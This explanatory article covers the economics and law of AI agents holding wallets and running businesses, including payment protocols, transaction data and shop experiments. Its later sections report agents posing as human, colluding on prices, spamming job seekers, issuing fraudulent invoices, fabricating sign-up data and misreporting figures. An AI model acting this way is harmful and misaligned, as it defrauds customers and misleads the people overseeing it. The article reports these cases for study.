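# Economic consequences of AI agents that own assets and earn income

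## What it means for an AI agent to own or earn

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that people already use agents widely to produce software, conduct business and handle everyday personal tasks. Some agents now also hold digital wallets, sell services and run small businesses. Lawmakers in Delaware and Argentina are considering whether to allow companies managed by an AI agent. Critics worry that such agents could cause harm that nobody compensates, reduce tax revenue, or accumulate wealth outside human hands. Supporters think that owning property might give advanced AI systems a reason to obey the law.

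Much of this argument depends on what "own" and "earn" mean. Each word covers several conditions, and an agent can meet one without meeting the others.

### People, companies and agents

An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from the law of agency, under which a human agent, such as a broker, can sign a contract that binds the client. AI agents are not agents in this legal sense, at least in China, where the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on the question in January 2026. A chatbot had told a user that it would pay ¥100,000 if its answer proved wrong, and had suggested that the user sue. The user sued the company behind the chatbot and lost. The court held that AI is not a legal subject and cannot act as an agent or representative, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. The promise therefore bound nobody, because it was not a declaration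 by either the software or the company, as CTILS explains in *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*.

A legal person is a human being, or an entity such as a company, that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, describes legal personality in *AI and the Law* (2025) as a bundle of rights and obligations, and notes that different kinds of person can have different bundles. Temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of legal personality. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) distinguishes natural persons, whose rights are innate, from juristic persons, whose rights exist to help society run smoothly. It follows the traditional account that credits the idea of juristic persons to Pope Innocent IV, who used it around 1250 to explain how a monastery could have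 rights without having a soul. A non-human can therefore be a legal person in principle, but only if someone with the authority to confer that status does so.

The company is the juristic person that matters most for this subject. A company owns its own assets and owes its own debts, and its owners usually have limited liability, meaning they do not normally pay those debts beyond what they invested. Someone who puts $10,000 into a company that collapses owing $1 million loses only the $10,000. English law makes this protection conditional on the company registering, naming its directors and the people with significant control over it, and filing annual accounts.

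Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, analyses legal personhood for AI as a grant of these same two things, limited liability and "asset partitioning" (keeping an entity's assets separate from those of the people behind it) (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). On this approach, an AI system could become a legal person without anyone settling whether it is conscious, much as companies did.

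### Control, title and the residual claim

Someone who owns a bicycle can ride it away, get a court to order a thief to return it, and keep the money from renting it out. With a business or digital money, different parties often hold these powers.

Practical control is the ability to move or spend an asset, regardless of who legally owns it. For example, a private key, which is a long secret number, gives its holder control over a digital asset such as a bitcoin, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald explains in *International draft principles to facilitate transactions in digital assets*. A thief can gain control by copying the key, and an owner who loses the only copy can no longer move or spend the asset. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules of private law, built its principles on digital assets around this kind of control. In a brief on those principles, the Asian Development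 Bank stresses that "control" is a functional concept that describes what someone can do, regardless of what local law permits. Control can still affect who has which property rights.

Legal title is ownership that courts recognise and enforce, and only a legal person can hold it. The D.C. Circuit relied on this point in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), after the computer scientist Stephen Thaler named his "Creativity Machine" program as the sole author of a picture it had made. Under the US Copyright Act, a copyright belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so the court reasoned that an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author. This was one of several arguments the court used to interpret the Act. It took for granted that "machines do not have property" and made no general ruling on AI ownership.

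The residual claim is the right to whatever is left after a business has paid its costs and debts. A shopkeeper who runs her own shop has this claim and also makes the decisions. In a large public corporation, according to the legal reference site FindLaw, shareholders have the residual claims but little direct say in management, while managers have control and only a small share of the profits, if any. An AI agent running a company for its shareholders would take the managers' role in this familiar arrangement.

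Scholars disagree about which of these rights makes someone an owner. *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm* sets out one economic tradition, which identifies ownership with "residual rights of control", meaning the right to decide every use of an asset that contracts, custom and law leave open. This differs from a residual claim, which is a right to money. Henry Hansmann, a scholar of law and economics, defines a firm's owners as the people with the formal right both to control the firm and to take its profits, as quoted in the blog post *the ownership of firms* (2018). By this definition, a nonprofit has no owners, because nobody may take the surplus. For example, a charity that runs a hospital has title to the building and managers who control it, but no one has a residual claim. Large organisations without owners therefore already exist, although humans have always run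 them.

### Three ways to earn

Suppose that a customer pays $50 for a translation that an agent produces, and that the computing costs $20.

In the simplest arrangement, the $50 goes into the principal's bank account, and the agent earns it only in the sense that a taxi earns money for the firm that owns it.

In another arrangement, the $50 goes to a wallet that the agent controls. A wallet is software that holds the keys needed to move digital money. The agent pays the $20 itself and keeps the other $30 for tomorrow's computing. It can keep working as long as customers cover its bills, even if its principal stops paying attention. But its legal position has not changed, and the $30 still belongs to somebody else.

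The agent would earn the $50 in the full sense only if the customer owed it to the agent, which could then sue in its own name if the customer refused to pay. No AI system has that right today.

Even among humans, the law has not always let those who produce something valuable own it. The judges in *Thaler* noted that married women in nineteenth-century America wrote books eligible for copyright when the law forbade them to own the copyrights.

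Reports of an agent's earnings need care because "it earned $50" and "it earned $30" can describe the same job, and neither statement specifies who may keep the money.

### Four cases

| Case | Who controls the money | Who has legal title | Who profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's agent spends its employer's money | The agent, within limits that the employer sets | The employer | The employer |
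| An agent alone holds the key to a wallet | The agent | Normally the person or company it acts for | The title-holder in law; in practice, whoever the agent pays |
| An agent manages a company that a person owns | The agent, until the owner replaces it | The company | The owner, through the shares |
| A program keeps trading after its owner dies or vanishes | The program | The heirs, the state or the missing owner | Nobody, until a claimant turns up and gains access |

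The shop agent is like a clerk with a company card. If it buys too much stock, the employer bears the loss and can cancel the card the same day.

An agent that alone holds the key to a wallet can move the coins in it, but under US law it cannot own property, take on obligations or bear liability, as PYMNTS reports in *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). A court could declare that the coins belong to the person who deployed the agent, but that person could not move them without the key, so the right may be worth very little. The agent's control may not be complete, however, because whoever runs its computer may be able to copy the key or switch the machine off.

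When an AI agent manages a company for a human owner, the company owns the inventory and the bank balance, and the human owns shares in the company. In a corporation, shares carry both the residual claim and a formal right of control, and LibreTexts' *Who Owns a Firm* treats the two together as the basis of ownership. The agent has the practical control of a manager, and the owner can dismiss it, but an owner who no longer understands the business may not use that power.

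In the last case, death and disappearance have different effects. A dead person's property passes to heirs or, where there are none, to the state in countries such as Britain, so title never lapses. A missing person keeps title, at least for a time, but nobody can find them to enforce it or to hold them to account. Meanwhile, the program may go on selling its service and paying for its server. It is then an ownerless agent in the practical sense that it has no identifiable human or corporate owner. Unlike Hansmann's nonprofit, which is ownerless by design and has named people in charge, this agent has nobody in charge and became ownerless without anyone planning it.

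### The legal position in late 2026

An AI system is not a legal person in the United States, England and Wales, China or the European Union.

US law does not recognise AI systems as persons with their own rights and duties, but it has yet to settle whether they are products, services or something else, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to ban AI personhood, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted them. The Utah Legislature (2024) forbade government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and defined the term to include the rights of persons "other than an individual", so the ban also covers the kind of personhood that corporations have. Tennessee's law, which FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records as complete in April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware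 and "any type of machine" from the word "person" throughout the state's code. In September, Kentucky representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be used to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

These statutes did not remove any rights from AI systems, which had none. AI Frontiers argues that the statutes mainly affect judges, who might otherwise have extended personhood to AI systems case by case.

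The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued its final statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be liable, so responsibility must fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use them. China's Supreme People's Court took the same position in guidance to courts on 7 September, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*. Both documents concern liability and don't set out to decide who owns an agent's wallet, but their shared premise also affects property, because the capacity to own and the capacity to owe both depend on legal personality.

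The European Union came closest to a different answer in February 2017, when the European Parliament suggested that the autonomy of robots raised the question of a new category of legal personality. An EU expert group found no need for one for liability purposes. Sarah Cameron, a technology lawyer, agreed in comments published by Juta, and asked where such a legal person would get the money to pay claims. The Law Commission found that nobody had taken the Parliament's idea further. Also in 2017, Saudi Arabia announced "citizenship" for a robot named Sophia, which some commentators saw as a publicity move.

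So whatever an AI agent holds today legally belongs to someone else or has no identifiable owner. The American bans leave one opening, because they do not address whether a non-person may run a company, which is a legal person. Delaware is exploring roughly this kind of entity, and Hoel and Aguirre object that it would give the agent a corporation's rights in practice. If a human owned the company, the agent would control its assets, but the company would hold title to them and the human would receive the profits.

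### What depends on AI holding assets

If a translation agency replaces its staff with AI agents, the translators lose their wages because AI does the work, whether the profit goes to a human shareholder or stays in a wallet that an agent controls. But if a program whose owner has vanished cheats a customer, the customer has nobody to sue, and would be better off if an identifiable, solvent person owned the program.

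Many claims about AI agents and money mix these two kinds of effect. It helps to separate the consequences that require AI to hold assets from those that would follow even if humans owned every agent. For the first group, it also matters whether the AI needs legal title or only control. AI Frontiers warns that property rights could help a powerful AI system accumulate wealth at everyone else's expense, but concedes that a sufficiently powerful one might do so without legal status.

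## Agents that hold wallets and pay their own costs

A wallet gives an agent control of money without legal title to it. Usually, a developer puts a small sum into the wallet, and the agent spends it on whatever a task requires without asking for approval each time. Typical purchases include current web data, help from a more capable AI model and security checks on software code, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

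A self-funding agent would not need an allowance, because its income would cover its running costs. The payment technology for this already handles millions of transactions a month, but paying customers are much harder to find.

### How an agent makes a payment

Suppose a developer gives an agent $20 to look up contact details for several hundred companies. The developer creates a wallet and sends it $20 in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a token meant to hold the value of a currency. The company Circle issues USDC and ties it to the US dollar. The agent's software can then use the wallet's private key to sign payments. Bitcoin would be less suitable because the agent's budget would rise and fall with its price.

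The agent can spend the money through x402, a set of technical rules that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s for a form of payment that never caught on. Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain research company TRM Labs, describes how it works:

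1. The agent asks a web server for something, such as one company's contact details.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a price, say one cent.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that amount and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, which is a service that processes x402 payments, checks the signature and records the transfer on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The facilitator also pays the ledger's network fee.
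5. The server sends the contact details.

Each signature covers one fixed amount, and the seller never receives the key.

Card fees are too high for payments of a few cents. The payment processor Stripe charges 2.9% plus 30 cents for a standard online card payment in the US (Jin, Wu and colleagues, *The Web4 Agent Economy*, 2026), so a one-cent purchase would cost more than 30 cents to process. More than 87% of x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built, are for less than 10 cents. Base's network fees are far lower than card fees but still take about a fifth of a typical payment (Bitquery, *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month*, 2026).

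The simplest spending limit is the agent's balance, since an agent cannot lose more than it holds. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how people combine the two technologies, describes other controls. A developer can cap how much the agent spends or how often it pays, and can add an automatic cut-off for when spending suddenly speeds up. Jin and colleagues classified 377 problem reports from projects that build agents and their payment tools, and found that missing security controls were the most common complaint. Some projects responded by isolating the power to sign payments and adding a confirmation step.

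### Google's protocol and the card networks

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes purchases that an agent makes for a person, such as a flight, from payments between programs, which are usually well under a dollar. An ordinary card works well for buying the flight, but showing that the traveller asked for it is harder.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. If someone tells an agent to find a flight to Rome for under $200, one mandate records the instruction, another records the flight and its price, and a third links the approval to the payment. The payment can be made by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. Visa Intelligent Commerce and the Trusted Agent Protocol take a similar approach for card payments, extending existing fraud checks and authorisation to purchases that an agent starts. OpenAI and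 Stripe have a protocol for completing a purchase inside a chatbot conversation.

Under these schemes the money can stay in the customer's account until the purchase, so agents can evidently do a great deal of buying without holding any assets. By May 2026 the Chinese payment service Alipay had announced that its AI Pay handled more than 120 million transactions in one week, including food and drink orders placed through a chatbot. x402 took more than a year to reach a similar total on Base.

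The card companies are also moving into very small payments. Stripe and the payments company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol in March 2026 with contributions from Visa. According to the data company Dune, an agent can authorise a spending limit at the start of a session and then make many tiny payments against it without a separate blockchain transaction for each. In its first few weeks the protocol settled about $25,000 over roughly 115,000 transactions. The foundation behind x402 launched in July 2026 with 40 members, and Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google have joined it.

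### How many x402 payments are real purchases

Grigera Naón reports that the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted about 1,500 x402 payments on Base by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. About 90% of the active wallets Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests that developers are paying for ongoing work and not just trying the system once.

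The number of payments is weak evidence of trade because inflating it costs almost nothing. Facilitators pay the network fees, so anyone can send the same few dollars back and forth between their own wallets millions of times. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the money behind 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, including who had funded the paying wallets and where the recipients sent the money next.

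About 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circulated within a closed group. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in a November 2025 campaign, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other. Another 64% of payments moved inside clusters of linked wallets, most of which shared a funder. In one cluster, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, and 98% of what the hub received went back to the original funder. Ling and colleagues don't call all of this fraud, since a platform that manages wallets for many customers could leave the same pattern, but the pattern still isn't evidence of independent buyers paying independent sellers. Only 15% of payments went to recipients with no visible link to the payer.

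The payments in the study totalled $44.1 million, of which between $187,861 and $20.3 million was genuine. The low figure includes only payments shown to have reached services in Coinbase's public catalogue from apparently unrelated buyers, so it omits any sales by private sellers outside the catalogue. The high figure includes every payment that Ling and colleagues could not prove fictitious, including $7.4 million that moved inside linked clusters.

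Some of the activity is also speculative. According to crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*, much of the early traffic came from PING, a memecoin (a token traded largely as a joke or a gamble) whose buyers had to pay through x402 to create their tokens.

Even a genuine purchase may not come from an AI agent, because an ordinary script leaves the same record. Hodge started with $52.7 million in payments made on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. He then looked for small payments of varying size, assuming that an agent tries different services while a script repeats the same purchase. Depending on how strict he made the test, between 0.6% and 7.5% of this remainder passed, or roughly $154,000 to $1.9 million over 16 months. An agent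 that buys the same thing every day would fail the test, so the true share may be higher. Hodge estimates that agents currently move $5,000 to $11,000 a month.

Other estimates are much larger. Bitquery counted $2.59 billion in August 2026 across five blockchains, but 88% of it passed through one contract that people use to move USDC between blockchains. Those transfers use the same kind of signature as x402 but have nothing to do with agents. Two repeating loops made up 83% of the payments that did look like an agent's. In one loop, a single wallet had been paying the same address about three times a second for 52 days.

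The data company Artemis is more optimistic. Its filter put artificial activity at about 90% in x402's early days but in the 20% range by early 2026, according to Four Pillars' *Where you at, x402?* (2026). Visa, which worked with Artemis, reports $15.0 million in payments by April 2026 after excluding identified tests and wash trading (trading with oneself to fake business). The disagreement with Ling and colleagues may mostly concern payments inside linked clusters, where their study has the stronger case because it traces the money to its source.

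| Count | Period | Payments | Value | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitquery | August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.59 billion | Every payment with this type of signature on five blockchains |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | Payments through known facilitators on three blockchains |
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | Payments through known facilitators on Base |
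| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | x402 payments after excluding identified tests and wash trading |
| Jin and colleagues | 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,049 | Payments through known facilitators on Base |

Some of this trade is ordinary commerce. Firecrawl sells web scraping, the automatic collection of text from websites, for one cent a query. Sales teams' agents pay a few cents a time for business contacts from a service called StableEnrich, according to *AI agents are starting to buy things. But how much?*. Bitquery found that 97% of the sellers on Base with at least 1,000 payments in July 2026 were still trading in August, compared with 5% of those with fewer than ten.

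### Who can still stop an agent with a wallet

A wallet automates an agent's payments by removing the step in which a human approves them, but it does not make the agent autonomous. Companies that build wallets for agents often claim that it does, because the agent can then earn, spend and survive on its own. Allen and colleagues list this claim among the misconceptions of their field. They distinguish "intelligence autonomy", which a system has if it acts on its own perception and learning rather than only following fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", which it has if other people cannot tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither, because it does not make the agent more intelligent and whoever runs the agent's server can still turn it off. Banks and card companies can also automate payments with ordinary software.

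Several parties can stop an agent even if it alone holds the key to its money. The company that hosts its computing can switch off the machine, however much the wallet contains. The company that provides its AI model can close the account, which leaves the program running with nothing to make its decisions. Neither company gains access to the money this way, but the agent can no longer spend it.

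Circle and its larger competitor Tether can freeze the stablecoins they issue, and they do so in response to sanctions requests. Hodge found that 99.6% of the value in x402 payments was in USDC, Circle's stablecoin, which gives Circle a strong position. An agent with a frozen balance might keep running for a while, but it could not use those tokens to pay its bills.

According to Allen and colleagues, US financial regulation applies mainly at cryptocurrency exchanges, where people swap tokens for ordinary money. An exchange can refuse to convert an agent's tokens, which is a problem for a developer who wants to withdraw the profits and for any agent whose supplier accepts only dollars.

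These powers are useful only if someone notices a problem and can trace it to a wallet. Hodge points out that payments of a few cents are too small to trigger most financial checks and too numerous for a person to review. Public registries let people declare that they own a particular agent, but registration is voluntary and nobody verifies the claims.

In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) concludes that wallets could let agents stop depending on human intermediaries and become economic peers of humans. An agent can create a wallet without the identity document a bank would require, because any program can generate a key. Two agents that cannot sue each other could still trade through a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the payment and releases it once the work meets agreed conditions.

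Allen and colleagues accept part of this, since a blockchain can process an agent's payment on the same terms as a person's. But an agent needs more than the ability to pay. In Xu's own design, agents would buy computing and electricity through a separate system, and they would need income to do so.

### What it takes to break even

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, published in April, describe how an agent might support itself. It sells a service, pays for its computing, saves what is left and eventually funds a copy of itself, which does the same. The agent covers its costs when, over a day or a week,

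expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts.

An agent that completes half of its jobs still pays for the computing on all of them, so the income from each successful job must also cover the cost of a failed one.

Running an agent has become much cheaper. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, an AI model that its developer says can run continuously for about $1 an hour, or $24 a day. Revenue is the larger problem. One developer reported that their agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents a post, or $29 a day, and it appears to be revenue before costs.

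A 2025 BBC headline called Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, a "crypto millionaire". In Spore.fun, a project from 2024, agents compete and reproduce in a shared environment. Qu and colleagues note that most agents of this kind depend on a single source of money, usually memecoins. Memecoin fortunes come from speculators, so they are poor evidence that an agent can sell its work for more than the work costs.

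Sellers' earnings on x402 give a rough idea of the market a working agent would enter, although many of the sellers are ordinary businesses. Ling and colleagues found 624 recipients in Coinbase's catalogue that had been paid at least once. The median one had taken in $3.96 in total, and only 97 had reached $100. Across all sellers on Base, including those outside the catalogue, the median took in $2.50 in August 2026, according to Bitquery. An agent that costs $30 a day to run would need about 360 times that amount each month to cover its costs. Agents also sell to one another. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a running tally by a small data site, puts the total settled between agents at about $1.0 million, but does not show how often the same developer was on both sides.

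Qu and colleagues also cite agents' lack of skill as an obstacle. In a test from October 2025, the best agents completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved considerably since then, so this obstacle has probably shrunk faster than the shortage of customers. In response to doubts about profitability, they argue that an agent needs to make money only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time. That is reasonable for one agent, but the argument is weaker for an agent that plans to multiply, because a narrow market fills up quickly.

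### When a copy loses money

An agent that earns $40 a day and spends $30 on computing and services saves $10 a day. If a copy of it costs $500, the agent can fund one in 50 days.

Now suppose the copy finds no new customers, so the two agents split the same $40 of daily demand. Each earns $20 a day but still spends $30, so together they lose $20 a day, whereas the first agent alone made a profit of $10. The first agent used up its savings on the copy, so neither agent has savings to cover its losses.

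More generally, if customers spend D dollars a day and each agent costs C dollars a day to run, the market can support at most D/C agents. Here D/C is 40/30, so the market can support only one. Customers would have to spend $60 a day for two agents to break even, and $80 a day for each to save as quickly as the first one did.

If demand always kept up, the number of agents would double every 50 days and reach 512 after 450 days. Together they would need sales of $20,480 a day. All the x402 payments that Jin and colleagues counted on Base came to about $21,300 a day, including any money that people moved between their own wallets.

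Cheaper computing would help, though price cuts would offset some of the gain. If running costs fell from $30 to $15 a day, two agents could split the $40 that customers spend daily and each save $5. But competitors' costs would fall too, and some would cut their prices. If prices halved and customers bought no more than before, daily spending would drop to $20, which would again support only one agent.

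Where copying does pay, the developer may collect much of the profit. Qu and colleagues describe a wallet shared by all the copies, which gives the developer their combined income and lets the developer halt their growth by withdrawing the money. Each copy could instead have its own wallet and pass the developer part of any savings above a set amount. The developer could also let every copy keep all it earns, but would then receive nothing. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to come first, which would make the copies much like extra vending machines that a person buys with the takings from the original one.

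## What AI agents have earned when running businesses

Since early 2025, several companies have put AI agents in charge of small businesses and published the results. These tests are better evidence of useful work than counts of wallet payments, because the agents had to find customers who wanted what they offered. The best agents now make large profits in simulations, but agents have mostly lost money with real customers. No published test shows an agent earning enough to cover both its computing and the human labour it relied on.

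### A shop in Anthropic's office

For about a month in the spring of 2025, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the San Francisco office of its developer, Anthropic. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system. Staff from Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

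The shop lost money. Claudius was good at finding suppliers, and it refused orders for harmful items. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, which caused the shop's steepest loss. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount although they made up nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discounts, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. It also spent a night and a morning claiming to be a human who would deliver orders in person.

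According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its team regularly stepped in to help. The report attributes this to the agents' weak long-term planning and their tendency to put customers' happiness ahead of profit.

In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and opened machines in New York and London. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's follow-up that December, reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Claudius could also see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. A second agent designed T-shirts and other branded goods, many of which made a decent profit.

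Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message, Cash reported sales for the quarter of $2,649 against a target of $15,000 and miscalculated the difference by $64.

People still did much of the work. They delivered goods, stacked shelves and had to approve purchases, because Claudius could not pay suppliers itself. Staff stepped in when the two agents were about to agree to a contract fixing the future price of onions, which US law bans, and when Claudius offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic gave no figure for staff time or computing, but even modest help would matter in a business this small. At the 50% profit margin that Cash demanded,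 $2,649 of sales would leave about $1,325, enough for 53 hours of help at $25 an hour.

The customers were also friendly. Anthropic's employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for bargains, so the company lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Futurism, the newsroom's agents were given $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin after the reporters talked the shopkeeper into giving away its entire stock.

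### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs also runs a software version of this business, called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can, without help, from a vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The software calculates sales from factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week.

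Each model's score is its bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182, Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 and GPT-5.6 Sol with $9,619. The best models keep working at a steady rate all year and find good prices by haggling or switching suppliers.

The record has risen by about $822 a month. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times what the best model earns. At the current pace, models would need nearly five more years to reach that amount. But progress comes in jumps, and GPT-6 Astra scored $4,300 more than any other model.

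In a competitive version, several models run vending machines in the same place. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began to coordinate their prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. If a price-fixing agreement held, it would raise the agents' income without giving customers anything more, so a high balance in such a market would not prove that an agent ran its business well.

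A simulation can give every model the same market and rerun the year as often as testers like. It is a good test of whether a model can keep track of stock and cash over several thousand messages. But the software generates the customers, and they turn up whether or not the agent sells anything real people want.

### A shop with a lease and human staff

Andon Labs opened a shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood in April 2026. It put Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, in charge of $100,000 and a three-year lease, and told it to make a profit. Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and deals with suppliers. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and hired two. In the first two weeks, Luna made scheduling mistakes and placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna said it could turn a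 profit in three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the early stock included two boxes of an imitation Connect Four game, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles, all without price tags. News reports in the opening weeks put revenue at about $2,000. By mid-September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. An SFGate reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model. The reporter had to order a can of soda from Luna by telephone, although a human clerk was at the counter.

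The balance fell by about $8,000 a month, but the full loss may be larger because Andon Labs may well be paying some of the bills separately. Luna's two full-time employees legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). If each earns $20 an hour, their wages would come to about $35,000 over five months. That would leave about $5,000 of the $40,000 decline, plus the shop's sales, to cover rent, stock and computing.

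The staff also do part of the managing. Felix Carson, one of the clerks, told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna keeps mistaking an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to pick it up. Carson still calls Luna a "decent manager" and praises its flexibility when employees need time off. In the summer, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written.

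The shop's website lists Luna as "Owner" and describes Andon Market as the city's first "AI-owned" boutique. Claudius's instructions also described it as the owner of its vending machine. Neither agent legally owned anything. Andon Labs' founders signed the shop's lease, and their company employs the staff, so Luna's position is like that of a manager with a company credit card.

### Online businesses that have to find customers

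Andon Market had a good location and a lot of press coverage. Agents with new websites have neither, and in tests so far they have struggled to attract buyers.

Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour test in which an agent had $350, an unlocked computer and a simple iPhone app that was already on sale. The agent made some sound changes to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach users. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. The test lost $447, with about $100 coming from the agent's cash and the rest presumably spent on computing.

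The company then gave seven models $300 each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They also earned nothing. They spent about $360 on purchases and $2,800 on computing, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Most paused themselves for much of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

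Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once. If a few of the strangers had paid, Qwen would have finished with the best results of the seven, and all of its income would have come from fraud. A revenue figure alone doesn't show whether customers received anything for their money.

The latest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had stricter rules. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. The agents had bank accounts, debit cards and web hosting, and they could buy advertising but could not contact strangers (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot. Andon Labs allowed no human help, though GPT-6.2 Astra asked for it 21 times.

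After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, before the cost of computing.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned customers away because it read the delivery rule too literally. Neon was the most independent, but it made up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not have. Fable found real demand for same-day printed funeral programmes and for the energy reports builders need for permits. The funeral programme business took in $338, more than any other, but also lost the most, $503.

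Fable came closer to breaking even than you would expect from its ranking. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 and brought in $698. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by humans. At the human rate, with the same number of clicks and average sale, it would have brought in about $1,640, nearly covering its spending.

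The cost of computing would still have produced a loss. Andon Labs did not publish that cost, but the agents in Bottleneck Labs' second test used an average of $400 of computing each over a similar period. At that rate, the 15 businesses would have used about $6,000 of computing, more than twice the reported loss. The models and their prices differ, so the true figure could be well above or below that.

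The test was also very short. Few human founders who opened a business on a Monday would expect it to be profitable by Thursday.

### Trading profits and gifts

Some of the best-known sums associated with AI agents did not come from selling anything to a customer.

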